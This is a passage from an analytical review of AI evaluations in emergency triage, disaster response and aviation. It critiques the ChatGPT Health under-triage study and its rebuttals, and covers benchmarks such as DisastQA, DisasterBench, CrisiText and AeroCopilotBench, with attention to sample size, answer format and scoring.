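According to the study's supplement, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma case in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetes case in 5 of 32. All five diabetes errors came from the version with laboratory results. The model often identified the danger and then discounted it. In the asthma case, it noted that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the diabetes case, it correctly identified ketoacidosis but judged that a mild case could wait a day.

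During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Girish Nadkarni, who co-wrote the study, said that the model handled textbook emergencies well but struggled when the urgency depended on time. This is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from one patient with asthma. The researchers ran the textbook cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

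Pooling all six scenarios gives 33 under-triaged responses out of 192, or 17.2%. Neither this figure nor the 51.6% is a general failure rate, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers wrote. Adding a few more cases like the asthma one would raise the pooled rate.

The number of responses makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Responses to the same scenario tend to be alike, so each new one adds less information than a response to a new emergency would. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering shrinks the effective sample:

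design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho

Here m is the number of responses per base scenario, and rho is the correlation between responses to the same scenario. If rho is 0, every response counts in full. If rho is 1, all the responses to a scenario are identical, so the repeats add no information.

Each emergency scenario produced 32 responses (two versions times 16 variants). If we assume, for illustration, that responses to the same scenario have a correlation (rho) of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.5 = 16.5. The 64 responses from the two scenarios then carry about as much information as four independent ones (64 / 16.5 ≈ 4). The true correlation may well be higher. A standard estimate from the two counts, 28 of 32 and 5 of 32, puts rho at about 0.67, although two scenarios are too few to estimate it well. Two failures in four independent cases would be compatible with a true failure rate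 from about 7% to 93%.

The variants were still useful for their original purpose. Each vignette appeared with and without the misleading remark, so the researchers could separate the remark's effect from the difficulty of the case.

### The reviewers' objections

In the published peer review file, one reviewer raised the sample size. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that the emergency sample was small, but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could cause real harm. They added the textbook emergencies in response. The reviewer then wrote that the model seemed to handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer also objected to the figure of 960, because the variants had barely changed the model's answers and so could hardly count as separate tests.

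The same reviewer thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the lettered answer choices, which made the scoring reproducible, and listed the format as a limitation. They confirmed that they hadn't tried any other wording. The reviewer also asked whether the model's stated confidence predicted its errors. Confidence averaged 79% on correct answers and 76% on wrong ones, and the link between confidence and accuracy disappeared when the researchers compared responses to the same vignette.

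Another reviewer questioned whether the test mattered much in practice, since most people with an emergency would call an ambulance instead of opening a chatbot. The researchers replied that some people would ask anyway, that OpenAI's own HealthBench tests emergency referrals, and that a missed emergency does far more harm than an unnecessary visit. These are good reasons to run the test, and OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, so even a rare error could affect many of them. But two scenarios are too few to produce the reliable error rate needed to estimate how many.

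### Whether the forced letter caused the failures

In March 2026 David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera of Macquarie University published a rebuttal, arguing that the failures came more from the exam-style prompt than from limits in the models' ability. Their revised paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), reports the original experiment and a larger one that changed their conclusion.

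In the original experiment, the researchers tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. In the exam format, the models faced the same restrictions as ChatGPT Health. In the natural format, the models received an ordinary message from a patient and replied freely. Two other model calls then converted each reply into one of the four levels. The models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time in the natural format.

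The asthma case produced a much larger gap. The researchers kept the patient's details the same, changed only the form of the answer, and ran each model 25 times per format. When forced to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats.

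This is strong evidence that a forced letter can make a model fail a case, but the experiment has several weaknesses as a rebuttal:

- Language models drafted the scenarios under a physician's direction. The patient with ketoacidosis had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, so this case was much easier to recognise than the mild one in the original study.
- GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the free replies, and both were also among the models under test.
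- ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, so the researchers never tested the product itself.
- The natural format removed the models' standing instructions as well as the letters, so the overall gain of about six points has more than one possible cause.

The researchers also ran two models on the original study's prompts, using all 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma and diabetes vignettes. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care all 16 times on both vignettes. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 7 times on the asthma case and 9 times on the diabetes case. GPT-5.2 had failed the critics' asthma case when it had to choose a letter, but it passed the original asthma case in the same format. Opus did the reverse. The wording of a case evidently matters as well as the answer format.

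The misleading remark also had a large effect on Opus, which chose emergency care for the diabetic patient in all eight variants without the remark but in only one of the eight with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no such effect in clear cases, so their result for ChatGPT Health may not apply to other models.

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined where the letter format has its effect inside three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to tell emergencies from other cases using the model's internal activity. The classifier separated the two almost perfectly when it used activity from the part of the prompt that described the patient, whether or not the prompt went on to ask for a letter. It did less well with activity from the point just before the model chose its letter. The models seem to represent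 the urgency while processing the case but make less use of it when choosing an answer.

The effect of answer format on accuracy depended on the model. Free text raised Gemma 3 4B's score by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the larger Gemma 3 12B's by 10 points. Qwen3-8B also did slightly worse in free text, but the difference could be due to chance. A test designer therefore can't correct for the letter format by adding a fixed number of points.

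### The retest on the original vignettes

For their larger experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues returned to the 60 original vignettes, using only the basic variant of each, in which the patient is a white man and there is no misleading remark or obstacle to care. They tested six models in four formats, combining two wordings of each case with two forms of answer. One wording was the original, and the other was a rewrite in a patient's style with the same facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

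The results contradicted the critics' earlier finding. Across all 60 vignettes, the models scored 81.8% on the original prompt, 78.7% when they replied freely to the patient-style message, and 84.4% when they read that message but had to answer with a letter.

The table shows how often the six models chose the emergency department for the four vignettes that the 51.6% figure is based on. Where the two judges of the free replies disagreed, it gives both counts.

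| Wording and form of answer | Diabetes, with results | Diabetes, symptoms only | Asthma, with results | Asthma, symptoms only | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 16.7% |
| Original, free reply | 6 of 6 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 35.4% |
| Patient-style, letter | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 20.8% |
| Patient-style, free reply | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 50.0% |

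The same six models missed from a sixth to half of the emergencies, depending on how the researchers asked and scored the question. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of these four basic variants. Like the original figure, these percentages come from too few scenarios to be reliable.

The free replies explain much of the rise. For the diabetic patient without laboratory results, a typical reply said this looked like ketoacidosis. It told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so they often recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Every free reply that counted as under-triage in these four cases received that level.

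Whether a conditional reply is a failure depends on what the patient does next. A patient with a glucose meter may follow the advice and reach hospital within the hour, while one without a meter may remember only that it was fine to be seen later that day. A keyword search suggested that about 60% of the free replies made the choice of care depend on information the model didn't have. It also suggested that 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before anyone could answer.

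The critics also dispute the answer key for the asthma case. The physician who checked a sample of the replies did not think a patient who could speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses necessarily needed the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay in such a case. The three physicians who set the original key and the one who disputed it were all authors on the papers concerned.

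Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation improves triage. They now argue that the format can raise or lower the score. They also acknowledge that they compared separate replies, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models giving different advice and how much from the scoring.

### Whether the test flatters the models or understates them

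Ramaswamy and colleagues call their test conservative because the vignettes are clear and complete, whereas real patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. The Oxford trial with 1,298 people supports their claim about how people behave. If ChatGPT Health's users behave the same way, it would miss even more emergencies in practice than in the test.

The study's own results only partly support this argument. Removing the laboratory results and other findings lowered overall accuracy from 77.9% to 54.6%, but mostly because the model became more cautious about mild cases. It under-triaged 46.9% of emergencies without the findings and 56.2% with them, although that difference could be due to chance. In the critics' retest, however, most of the under-triage in free replies came from the symptoms-only vignettes. Missing information can therefore make a model either more or less cautious.

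The critics originally argued that the exam format made capable models look unsafe, and their asthma experiment supports this for three models. But the retest suggests the opposite, as does AcuityBench, in which all twelve models under-triaged more in free replies than when they picked a level. The evidence so far doesn't justify treating 51.6% as either a minimum or an exaggeration.

OpenAI also objected to the format. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that the study didn't reflect typical use. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the product would have asked the asthma patient the right questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing this by scripting the patient's answers in advance and scoring the model's advice only after it has had a chance to ask questions. They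 call this the most important missing experiment, but they haven't run it either.

Testing the underlying models isn't enough to predict how the product behaves, because a developer can give the same model different instructions. In a small extension of the retest, the critics asked models to reason like an experienced frontline clinician. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, its best result in any format, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%, its worst. The critics ran each configuration only once per case, so the exact figures are uncertain.

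Since January, OpenAI has also renamed the product "Health in ChatGPT" and, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, is making it available to all eligible adults in the United States. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* reports that every GPT-5.6 model did better than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. That suggests the advice has improved overall, but an average score across many health tasks doesn't show whether the product would now tell the asthma patient to go to hospital.

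### Tests with more emergencies

Several other studies from 2026 cover many more distinct emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao et al., July 2026) tested three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 of which described emergencies. Two respiratory physicians scored the free-text replies without knowing which model had written them. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the emergencies, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

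The study didn't force models to answer with a letter or use a model to judge the replies, so neither can explain these failures. The rates come from 50 separate questions, which also makes them much more informative than a rate based on two scenarios. However, the researchers deliberately included equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions, so the rates don't reflect the mix of questions that patients send.

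The researchers asked every question twice, several days apart. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94.0% of the questions and Grok 4.1 to 84.7%. A patient who asks only once can't know whether asking again would have produced different advice.

Consistent answers can still be unsafe. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on Japanese symptom vignettes and reduced the randomness in its output almost to zero. The answers became more repeatable, but the model still under-triaged cases with clear warning signs.

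Chatbots missed a smaller share of psychiatric emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) defined 28 combinations of condition and risk, such as an eating disorder that threatens physical health. GPT-5.4 wrote a vignette for each combination at four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked all 112. For each vignette, 15 chatbots received a long message containing all the relevant facts and chose a level of urgency. They under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%.

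The confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 15.9% because Weilnhammer and colleagues accounted for repeated use of the same cases and chatbots. Treating all 415 trials as independent would have narrowed it to about 4% to 8%. This difference reflects the design effect in a study with 28 emergency vignettes, and the problem is far worse with two scenarios.

The few answers that weren't urgent enough resembled those in the asthma case. The chatbots often identified that the person was deteriorating badly but chose the 24-to-48-hour level because a standard sign of emergency, such as active suicidal intent, was missing. However, 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent, and the chatbots were right in only about a fifth of the cases that called for an assessment within a week. A service that followed their advice would miss few emergencies but could send many people to urgent appointments they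 didn't need.

Human clinicians also found these vignettes difficult. Fifty clinicians rated the cases, and pairs who rated the same case chose the same level 63% of the time. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used the clinicians' ratings as the answer key, instead of the level GPT-5.4 had written each case to represent, the rate of missed emergencies rose slightly, to 8.1%.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* tested six models on 50 vignettes and reports an overall accuracy of 89.11%. The models generally recognised patients who needed the emergency department immediately, but were worse at distinguishing those who needed a routine appointment from those who could stay at home.

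Half of the urology vignettes required immediate emergency care, so a program that always recommended it would score 50%. The mix of cases can change an overall score considerably. ChatGPT Health was right in 66% of its responses to clear cases, but with the same error rates, it would have scored about 59% if half of those cases had been emergencies.

The urology test still covers only where a patient should go and how soon. A doctor leading a resuscitation has to choose a treatment, and the next choice depends on whether the first one worked. A written case can test each of these decisions separately, but the writer has to decide in advance how the patient responds. If the model chooses a drug the writer didn't expect, the next part of the case no longer follows from that choice.

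## Questions and planning tasks for disaster response

In a disaster, police, fire crews, hospitals, power companies and thousands of residents all make choices at once, and the best choice for each depends on what the others do, whereas in a medical vignette only the patient reacts to the model's choice. For example, evacuating a county along the coast road is sensible only if the next county isn't doing the same. Early reports also contradict each other, and nobody finds out afterwards what a different decision would have led to.

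Shortages can change the right answer even when the facts about a patient stay the same. SALT, a triage method for incidents with many casualties, has a grey category for people whom the available resources probably can't save, as *Simulations for Augmented Reality Evaluation for Mass Casualty Incident Triage* (2026) explains. Someone with severe burns might be put in grey if two ambulances have arrived, but in red, for immediate treatment, if twenty have. Anyone who writes an answer key with one colour for those burns has to assume a number of ambulances.

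Most existing tests therefore require a narrower answer, such as a colour assigned by fixed rules, a fact from a document or a sequence of software tools.

### Sorting casualties by rule

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is a widely used method that sorts casualties into four colours by breathing, circulation and consciousness. Green means minor injuries, yellow means treatment can wait, red means treatment now, and black means dead or beyond saving. The rules don't depend on how many ambulances are available, so every fully described patient has one correct colour.

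In *Syn-STARTS*, Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) used START to test six mostly older models, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4. The team had little earlier work to build on. In 2024, Franc and colleagues had tested ChatGPT on 380 simulated patients but hadn't released the cases. Kirch and colleagues had published 87 patients drawn from training materials, but only 3 of the 54 adults were black cases.

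Hagiwara and colleagues therefore had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, write new patients. Each case has a colour, a set of vital signs and a short description. In one, a 27-year-old woman has a severe head injury after a car crash. She has a pulse but is confused, and she is breathing 32 times a minute. Under START, anyone breathing more than 30 times a minute is red. Automatic checks confirmed that the colour followed from the vital signs, that the vital signs were medically possible, and that the description matched them. The researchers kept 2,000 cases, 500 of each colour.

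Three doctors then looked at 20 pairs of cases, each with one synthetic patient and one from the training materials, and couldn't tell which was which. This suggests that the synthetic cases resemble the training cases, but it is weaker evidence that either kind resembles a real crash site, because the training cases are also short and tidy. The six models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.92. With only six models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99.

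Here too, the mix of patients made a difference, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored significantly lower on a set with equal numbers of each colour than on one that copied the mix in the training materials.

If an ordinary program can work out the triage colour from the vital signs, a language model adds only the ability to read those signs from a description. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are static and unrelated. At a real crash, in contrast, a triage officer may have eight red patients and one ambulance, and a yellow patient may turn red while waiting.

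Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark*, started instead from real emergency department records and set the task of predicting which patients would go to intensive care or die in hospital. They used language models to clean and merge the data. The correct answers come from the records, so no expert had to write them, but the benchmark tests predictions about individual patients and doesn't test how to divide resources among them.

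### Finding facts in documents

Questions about facts are easier to mark. DisasterQA, a small test that Rajat Rawat released in 2024, has only multiple-choice questions. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, January 2026) is much larger, with 2,000 multiple-choice and 1,000 open questions spread evenly over eight types of disaster, including floods, disease outbreaks, industrial accidents and armed conflict.

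The questions began as short search queries such as "flood evacuation route", each paired with a highly relevant passage from a collection of disaster documents. A language model turned each query into a proper question and, for the multiple-choice set, wrote one right answer and three wrong ones. Researchers with backgrounds in disaster management then checked the drafts and rewrote 35% of the multiple-choice questions, 45% of the wrong options, and at least 80% of the reference answers to the open questions. Experts independently answered 1,000 of the multiple-choice questions and agreed with the answer key on 954.

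Some of the questions have little to do with emergencies. One asks which human activities cause acid rain. Another asks for a precaution to take with a hepatitis A test kit. The sensible option is to ventilate the room and wear protective equipment, and the alternatives are to store the kit in direct sunlight, throw it out with ordinary rubbish or use it only outdoors. People can answer this question without knowing anything about hepatitis, but the reviewers left it as the model had written it.

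Each model answered under three conditions:

- **Closed book:** the model gets the question and no documents.
- **Clean evidence:** it also gets the one passage that contains the answer.
- **Noisy evidence:** it gets that passage shuffled in with four others, which range from closely related to irrelevant.

Chen and colleagues scored replies to the open questions by how much of the reference answer they contained. Experts broke 200 of the reference answers into key points, about four per answer, and people checked every model's reply for each one. In one of the paper's examples, a wildfire burned 48,000 acres, forced 15,000 people to leave and made the air hazardous for three days. A reply that mentions only the evacuation covers one of the three key points, so it scores 33%. The method penalizes omissions but not mistakes, so a reply that covers every key point and then adds a dangerous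 instruction still scores 100%.

The table shows results for 6 of the 20 models. The first three columns give accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, and the last three give the share of key points covered.

| Model | Choice: closed | Choice: noisy | Choice: clean | Key points: closed | Key points: noisy | Key points: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.1% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 87.1% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
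| Gemini-3 Pro | 92.2% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 84.7% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 96.3% | 99.4% | 83.7% | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 88.7% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 79.1% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 80.3% | 89.8% | 98.1% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 74.6% | 82.9% | 88.1% | 69.7% | 85.7% | 90.1% |

The multiple-choice half is too easy to show differences between good models. When given the right passage, 15 of the 20 models scored above 97%. Qwen-3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, answered three-quarters of the questions correctly without any documents, which suggests that many of the wrong options are easy to rule out.

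Chen and colleagues' conclusion that performance "degrades sharply under realistic noise" holds for Gemma-7B, which lost 8 points on the multiple-choice questions and 20 on the key points when the irrelevant passages were added. The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5.2 dropped by 3 points and 1 point, and Gemini-3 Pro by 1 point and 5. All 20 models did better on the multiple-choice questions with noisy evidence than with none. These results suggest that an emergency office would be better off giving its model an imperfect document search than none, as long as the search usually finds the right page.

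The noisy condition is still much easier than working from conflicting reports. The right passage is always included, and for the open questions the model is instructed to choose one passage and answer from it. A duty officer who has one report that a bridge is open and another that it has collapsed can't find out which is true by choosing the more relevant report.

### Turning a request into a chain of tools

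In May 2026, largely the same team released a test of planning called *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026). *DisasterBench* gave 14 models descriptions of 26 software tools for disaster analysis and 233 requests that an emergency official might make. For each request, the model had to choose which tools to run, in what order and on what data.

Suppose an official wants to know how deep the water will be in vulnerable areas over the next few hours. The correct plan has three steps:

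1. Run the rainfall forecaster on the weather data the official supplied.
2. Run a converter that turns the forecast into the format the flood model needs.
3. Run the flood model on the converted forecast to predict water depth.

If the official also wants to know how fast traffic will move, a fourth tool can estimate speeds from the predicted depth. Each tool accepts only certain types of data, so the flood model can't use the forecast until the converter has run. For every step, the plan must list the tool, its inputs and outputs, and the earlier step it depends on.

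Chen and colleagues listed the valid connections between tools by hand, picked chains of one to nine steps, and had GPT-4o write a realistic request for each. They told GPT-4o not to mention any tool or the number of steps. Reviewers with backgrounds in remote sensing and disaster management went through every task twice. They checked that the request matched its chain and didn't give the answer away, and they revised or dropped ambiguous tasks. Few of the tasks are about floods. The flood model appears in only 10 of the 233, and most of the others involve analysing images.

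A plan passes only if it matches the key exactly. When a plan fails, a program checks it one step at a time, comparing the tool, then the inputs and outputs, then the links to earlier steps, and stops at the first difference. It checks for missing or extra steps at the end only if all the earlier steps match. If a language model's plan omits the converter and sends the rainfall forecast straight to the flood model, the program records a wrong tool at step 2 and ignores the rest, so that one missing step doesn't count as several errors.

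The researchers tried five ways of prompting the models, three of which are compared in the table. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and choosing the next tool.

| Model | Plan at once | Reason first | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.2% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.1% | 62.2% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.9% | 36.1% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.6% | 58.8% | 38.6% |
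| Ministral-3B | 10.3% | 21.0% | 36.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 44.9% | 51.4% | 54.3% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The best result in any format was 73.4%, which Gemini reached by generating several plans and voting on them. Longer plans were much harder. Gemini was almost perfect on one-step tasks but got only 53% to 61% of four-step tasks right. Across all models and methods, about 49% of first failures came from choosing the wrong tool and 36% from using the wrong data or links. Most of the rest came from unnecessary extra steps.

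ReAct had the highest average, but its prompt also contained the most worked examples, including the three-step flood chain described above. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of ReAct's lead came from reasoning step by step and how much from having seen similar answers.

Formatting also affected the scores. DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 57.9% to 36.1% when it had to reason before planning. When Chen and colleagues then turned on a setting that forces output into the required data format, the score rose to 62.2%. The model could evidently plan well enough, but its long reasoning had interfered with formatting the plan. An agency that used the model with that setting would avoid most of those failures.

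### What a valid plan is worth

A plan that matches the key shows that the model understood the request and knew how the tools fit together. In terms of the five claims, this is evidence about choice but not execution, because nobody ran these plans and the model never had to deal with a tool that crashed or returned a strange result.

A plan that works can also fail this test. In 32 of the tasks, one result feeds into several tools. For example, a request might require searching the same satellite image for damage to forest and to buildings. Neither search depends on the other, but the scoring rule compares plans step by step, so a plan that runs them in the opposite order from the answer key would fail. A plan that adds a harmless final step to describe the results in words would also fail.

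The larger problem is that a perfect plan can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the flood chain runs correctly and predicts a metre of water in two districts by midnight. The official still has to decide which district gets the only rescue boats, whether to order an evacuation on a forecast that could be wrong, and whether the police can keep the road open long enough. *DisasterBench* doesn't test these decisions, or the earlier decision to find out the flood depth.

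### Advice and public warnings

In two other tests, models have to give the advice itself. For *RESPONSE* (Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025), college-educated crowd workers looked at photographs of floods, fires and similar incidents. They named the main problem and a missing resource, such as clean air near a wildfire, and suggested what to do immediately, after a week and after a month, in at most 15 words per suggestion. GPT-4 turned the material into questions, and two environmental engineers checked a sample of the suggestions.

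Fifty evaluators then compared GPT-4's answers with the crowd workers' answers on 100 questions for each time frame and said which they would follow. For immediate action, they chose GPT-4's answer 37% of the time and the human one 57% of the time, with the rest tied. For action after a week or a month, they chose GPT-4's answer 58% of the time. The paper's abstract reports the immediate-action result as "37% human-evaluated correctness", which is easy to misread as accuracy. Both models in the study, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, are now several generations old.

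One question, about what to prioritise immediately after a river flood disrupts transport, shows why a single reference answer works badly here. The human answer was to announce the flooding, GPT-4's was to seek higher ground, and Claude's was to assess road safety and set up alternative routes. These would be good answers for a broadcaster, a resident and a highways department, but the question doesn't specify who is asking. Diallo and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of human answers, and about 70% had no clear preference.

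*CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection of public warnings. It is based on descriptions of almost 18,000 emergencies from FEMA's archive of alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. GPT-4o-mini divided each emergency into a series of events and wrote a warning for each event. The model followed advice on tone from an earlier study with a panel of 17 experts, and FEMA's published instructions on what people should do. It also wrote three deliberately bad versions of each warning. One, about ground saturated by heavy rain, opens with "Saturated Ground Chaos!" and suggests using towels to soak up water around the house.

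Two crisis communication experts reviewed 1,000 of the good warnings. They found wrong advice in 5 and made small edits to 38. At that rate, the full set of about 104,000 good warnings would contain around 500 with wrong advice, and any model trained on them could learn the errors.

The researchers used the collection to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on two kinds of emergency and tested it on a third to see how well it performed on an unfamiliar kind. A larger Llama model, acting as judge, chose the warnings from versions trained and prompted with FEMA's instructions 63% to 74% of the time, depending on which kind of emergency was left out of training. A model that writes warnings probably needs to be given the official advice for that hazard.

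The scoring is less convincing than the guidelines behind it. Part of the score measures how much a model's wording overlaps with GPT-4o-mini's, so a better warning in different words would lose points. The Llama judge agreed with people 83% of the time, but the researchers measured this on pairs of good and deliberately bad warnings. The judge mostly had to compare two competent warnings, where its agreement with people could be much lower. Gonella and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to check factual accuracy or the harm a misleading warning could do.

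### Simulated crowds for emergency planners

Language models can also simulate the public in an exercise. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, worked for 16 months with five university staff responsible for emergency preparedness and crisis communication. The staff were unhappy with tabletop exercises. One complained that these discussions assume a "blank human", with everybody behaving the same way.

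The researchers first simulated 100 students reacting online to a lockdown announcement, to show how misinformation might spread. The staff thought misinformation was an important problem but doubted that the simulation was useful, because they had no way to check it. Much of the real conversation would take place in private channels they couldn't see.

Li and colleagues then simulated an evacuation of the stadium during the annual graduation ceremony. The staff could watch this simulation, and they found many faults in the first version. It had no bottlenecks, no volunteers to direct the crowd, and no one with a disability who would need a ramp. The researchers added these and increased the crowd to 3,000. The staff began to use recordings of the simulation to train volunteers.

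The researchers attended the real ceremony in May 2025 and found that they had left out family and friends, who made up more than half of the people there. The worst crowding came from students trying to find them. The final version had about 13,000 simulated people, including families. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to decide where each person wanted to go and what they told others, and ordinary rules to control how they moved.

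The staff judged that the simulation matched the way crowds normally leave the ceremony, then used it to compare plans for severe weather. In the simulation, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner got 80% of the crowd out in 23% less time. Moving the volunteers made little difference. The staff also proposed an exit behind the stage, but dropped the idea when it worked less well in the simulation. They adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different types of emergency, and the northwest exit went to a formal feasibility review.

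The staff found the simulation most useful when they could check it against experience and had the authority to act on the results. In a bomb threat, for example, the local police would take over, so the staff could do less with the results. A simulation that realistically shows a crowd leaving a ceremony may not be realistic for a frightened crowd, and the researchers had no real emergency to compare it with. They also didn't test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

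### The missing test of an adviser

In the graduation study, the model played the role of the crowd, so the results can't show whether it would give a commander good advice. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that scored a language model as an adviser in a full exercise with several agencies, although one may exist.

Researchers have already run a similar comparison with human advisers. In *Telemedicine in Disaster Medicine*, Walter, Weber and colleagues (2026) divided seven treatment tents into four groups during a seven-and-a-half-hour mass-casualty exercise in Hamburg. One group had a physician on site, one had only emergency medical technicians, one had a physician advising remotely, and one had an experienced paramedic advising remotely. Their measures included the time taken to give the first treatment order.

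A language model could replace the remote adviser in such a design. Comparing tents advised by the model with tents that had a human adviser or none would directly test the claim about assistance. Researchers would need more tents or several exercises. With seven tents in four groups, at least one group has only one tent, and an unusually quick or slow team there could be mistaken for an effect of the adviser.

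## Aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

Light aircraft manufacturers publish the steps for handling an engine fire or a failed alternator, so test designers in aviation have a ready-made answer key that those in disaster response lack. Two aviation tests from 2026 don't use it. One tests the model's factual knowledge and the other its predictions, but neither tests whether it can carry out a checklist.

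### Questions and forecasts

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions written by people who had worked in air traffic management, ground operations and commercial flying. GPT-5.5 did best, with 82.7% correct, against an expert reference of about 95%. The reference is rough because it comes from a few volunteers at an aviation conference who answered only some of the questions. About half of the 300 questions concern airport ground operations, and only four describe complex scenarios. Brooker and Hughes deliberately left out safety-critical functions, so even a perfect score would reveal little about how a model would handle emergencies.

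Part of the gap between models and experts comes from the test itself. Brooker and Hughes examined the questions that all or nearly all models failed, and found and corrected two wrong answers in the key. Four other questions depend on a figure that the models are not given, and they kept these as extremely hard items.

One of the genuine failures closely resembles a cockpit result described below. The source manual requires a safety cone under the tail when an aircraft arrives at its stand. Nearly all the models instead chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice at airports.

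For *PilotBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 38 hours of real flights in two types of light aircraft and divided them into 708 segments, covering nine phases of a circuit around an airfield. The model reads the aircraft's recent positions and predicts its next position and attitude, meaning the tilt of its nose and wings. Conventional forecasting programs predicted these more accurately. The best of them, FlightPatchNet, had an average error of 7.01, while the language models compared with it had errors between 11.28 and 13.59. The language models did worst during the climb and the approach, when height, speed and engine settings change together.

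Wu and colleagues describe their overall score as 60% accuracy and 40% instruction-following and safety, but in their formula the 40% depends only on whether the reply has all the required fields, valid values and the right format. One model, QVQ-72B-Preview, supplied under 3% of the required fields and still scored 64 out of 100. *FLY-EVAL++* (2026), a later scoring protocol, makes the related objection that *PilotBench* supplies good flight data but no method for turning safety requirements into evidence that others can check.

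### A cockpit that responds to the model

*AeroCopilotBench* makes models carry out emergency procedures in an executable simulator. Yuan and colleagues chose two aircraft with public handbooks that list these procedures step by step. The Cessna 172S has fixed landing gear and one engine. The Piper PA-44-180 has retractable gear and two engines, so the model sometimes has to work out which engine has failed before shutting one down.

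The researchers wrote 12 scenario templates, each based on a handbook procedure. They produced 73 tasks from these templates by varying details such as the affected engine, the flap position or whether the aircraft is in cloud.

The simulator keeps track of three kinds of state:

- **Readable states** are those the model can look up, such as the airspeed or a warning light.
- **Writable states** are those it can set, such as a switch, a lever or a target speed.
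- **Hidden states** are facts it can only infer from their effects, such as whether a failed alternator will recover after a reset.

Rules based on the handbook connect the switches, hidden conditions and warning lights. When the model has put the right switches in the right positions, a hidden condition changes and the warning light goes out. The simulator rejects an impossible setting, but it carries out a dangerous one and records it.

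The model acts as the pilot monitoring, the crew member who works the aircraft's systems while the other pilot controls its path. The captain flies and chooses where to land.

Each task has a list of goals, some marked as critical, and a set of safety rules that apply throughout the run. The 73 tasks have 259 safety rules in total, but many tasks share the same ones, and only 40 are distinct. Yuan and colleagues traced these 40 rules to particular clauses in the handbooks. The rules take three main forms.

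| Form of rule | Example | Basis in the handbook |
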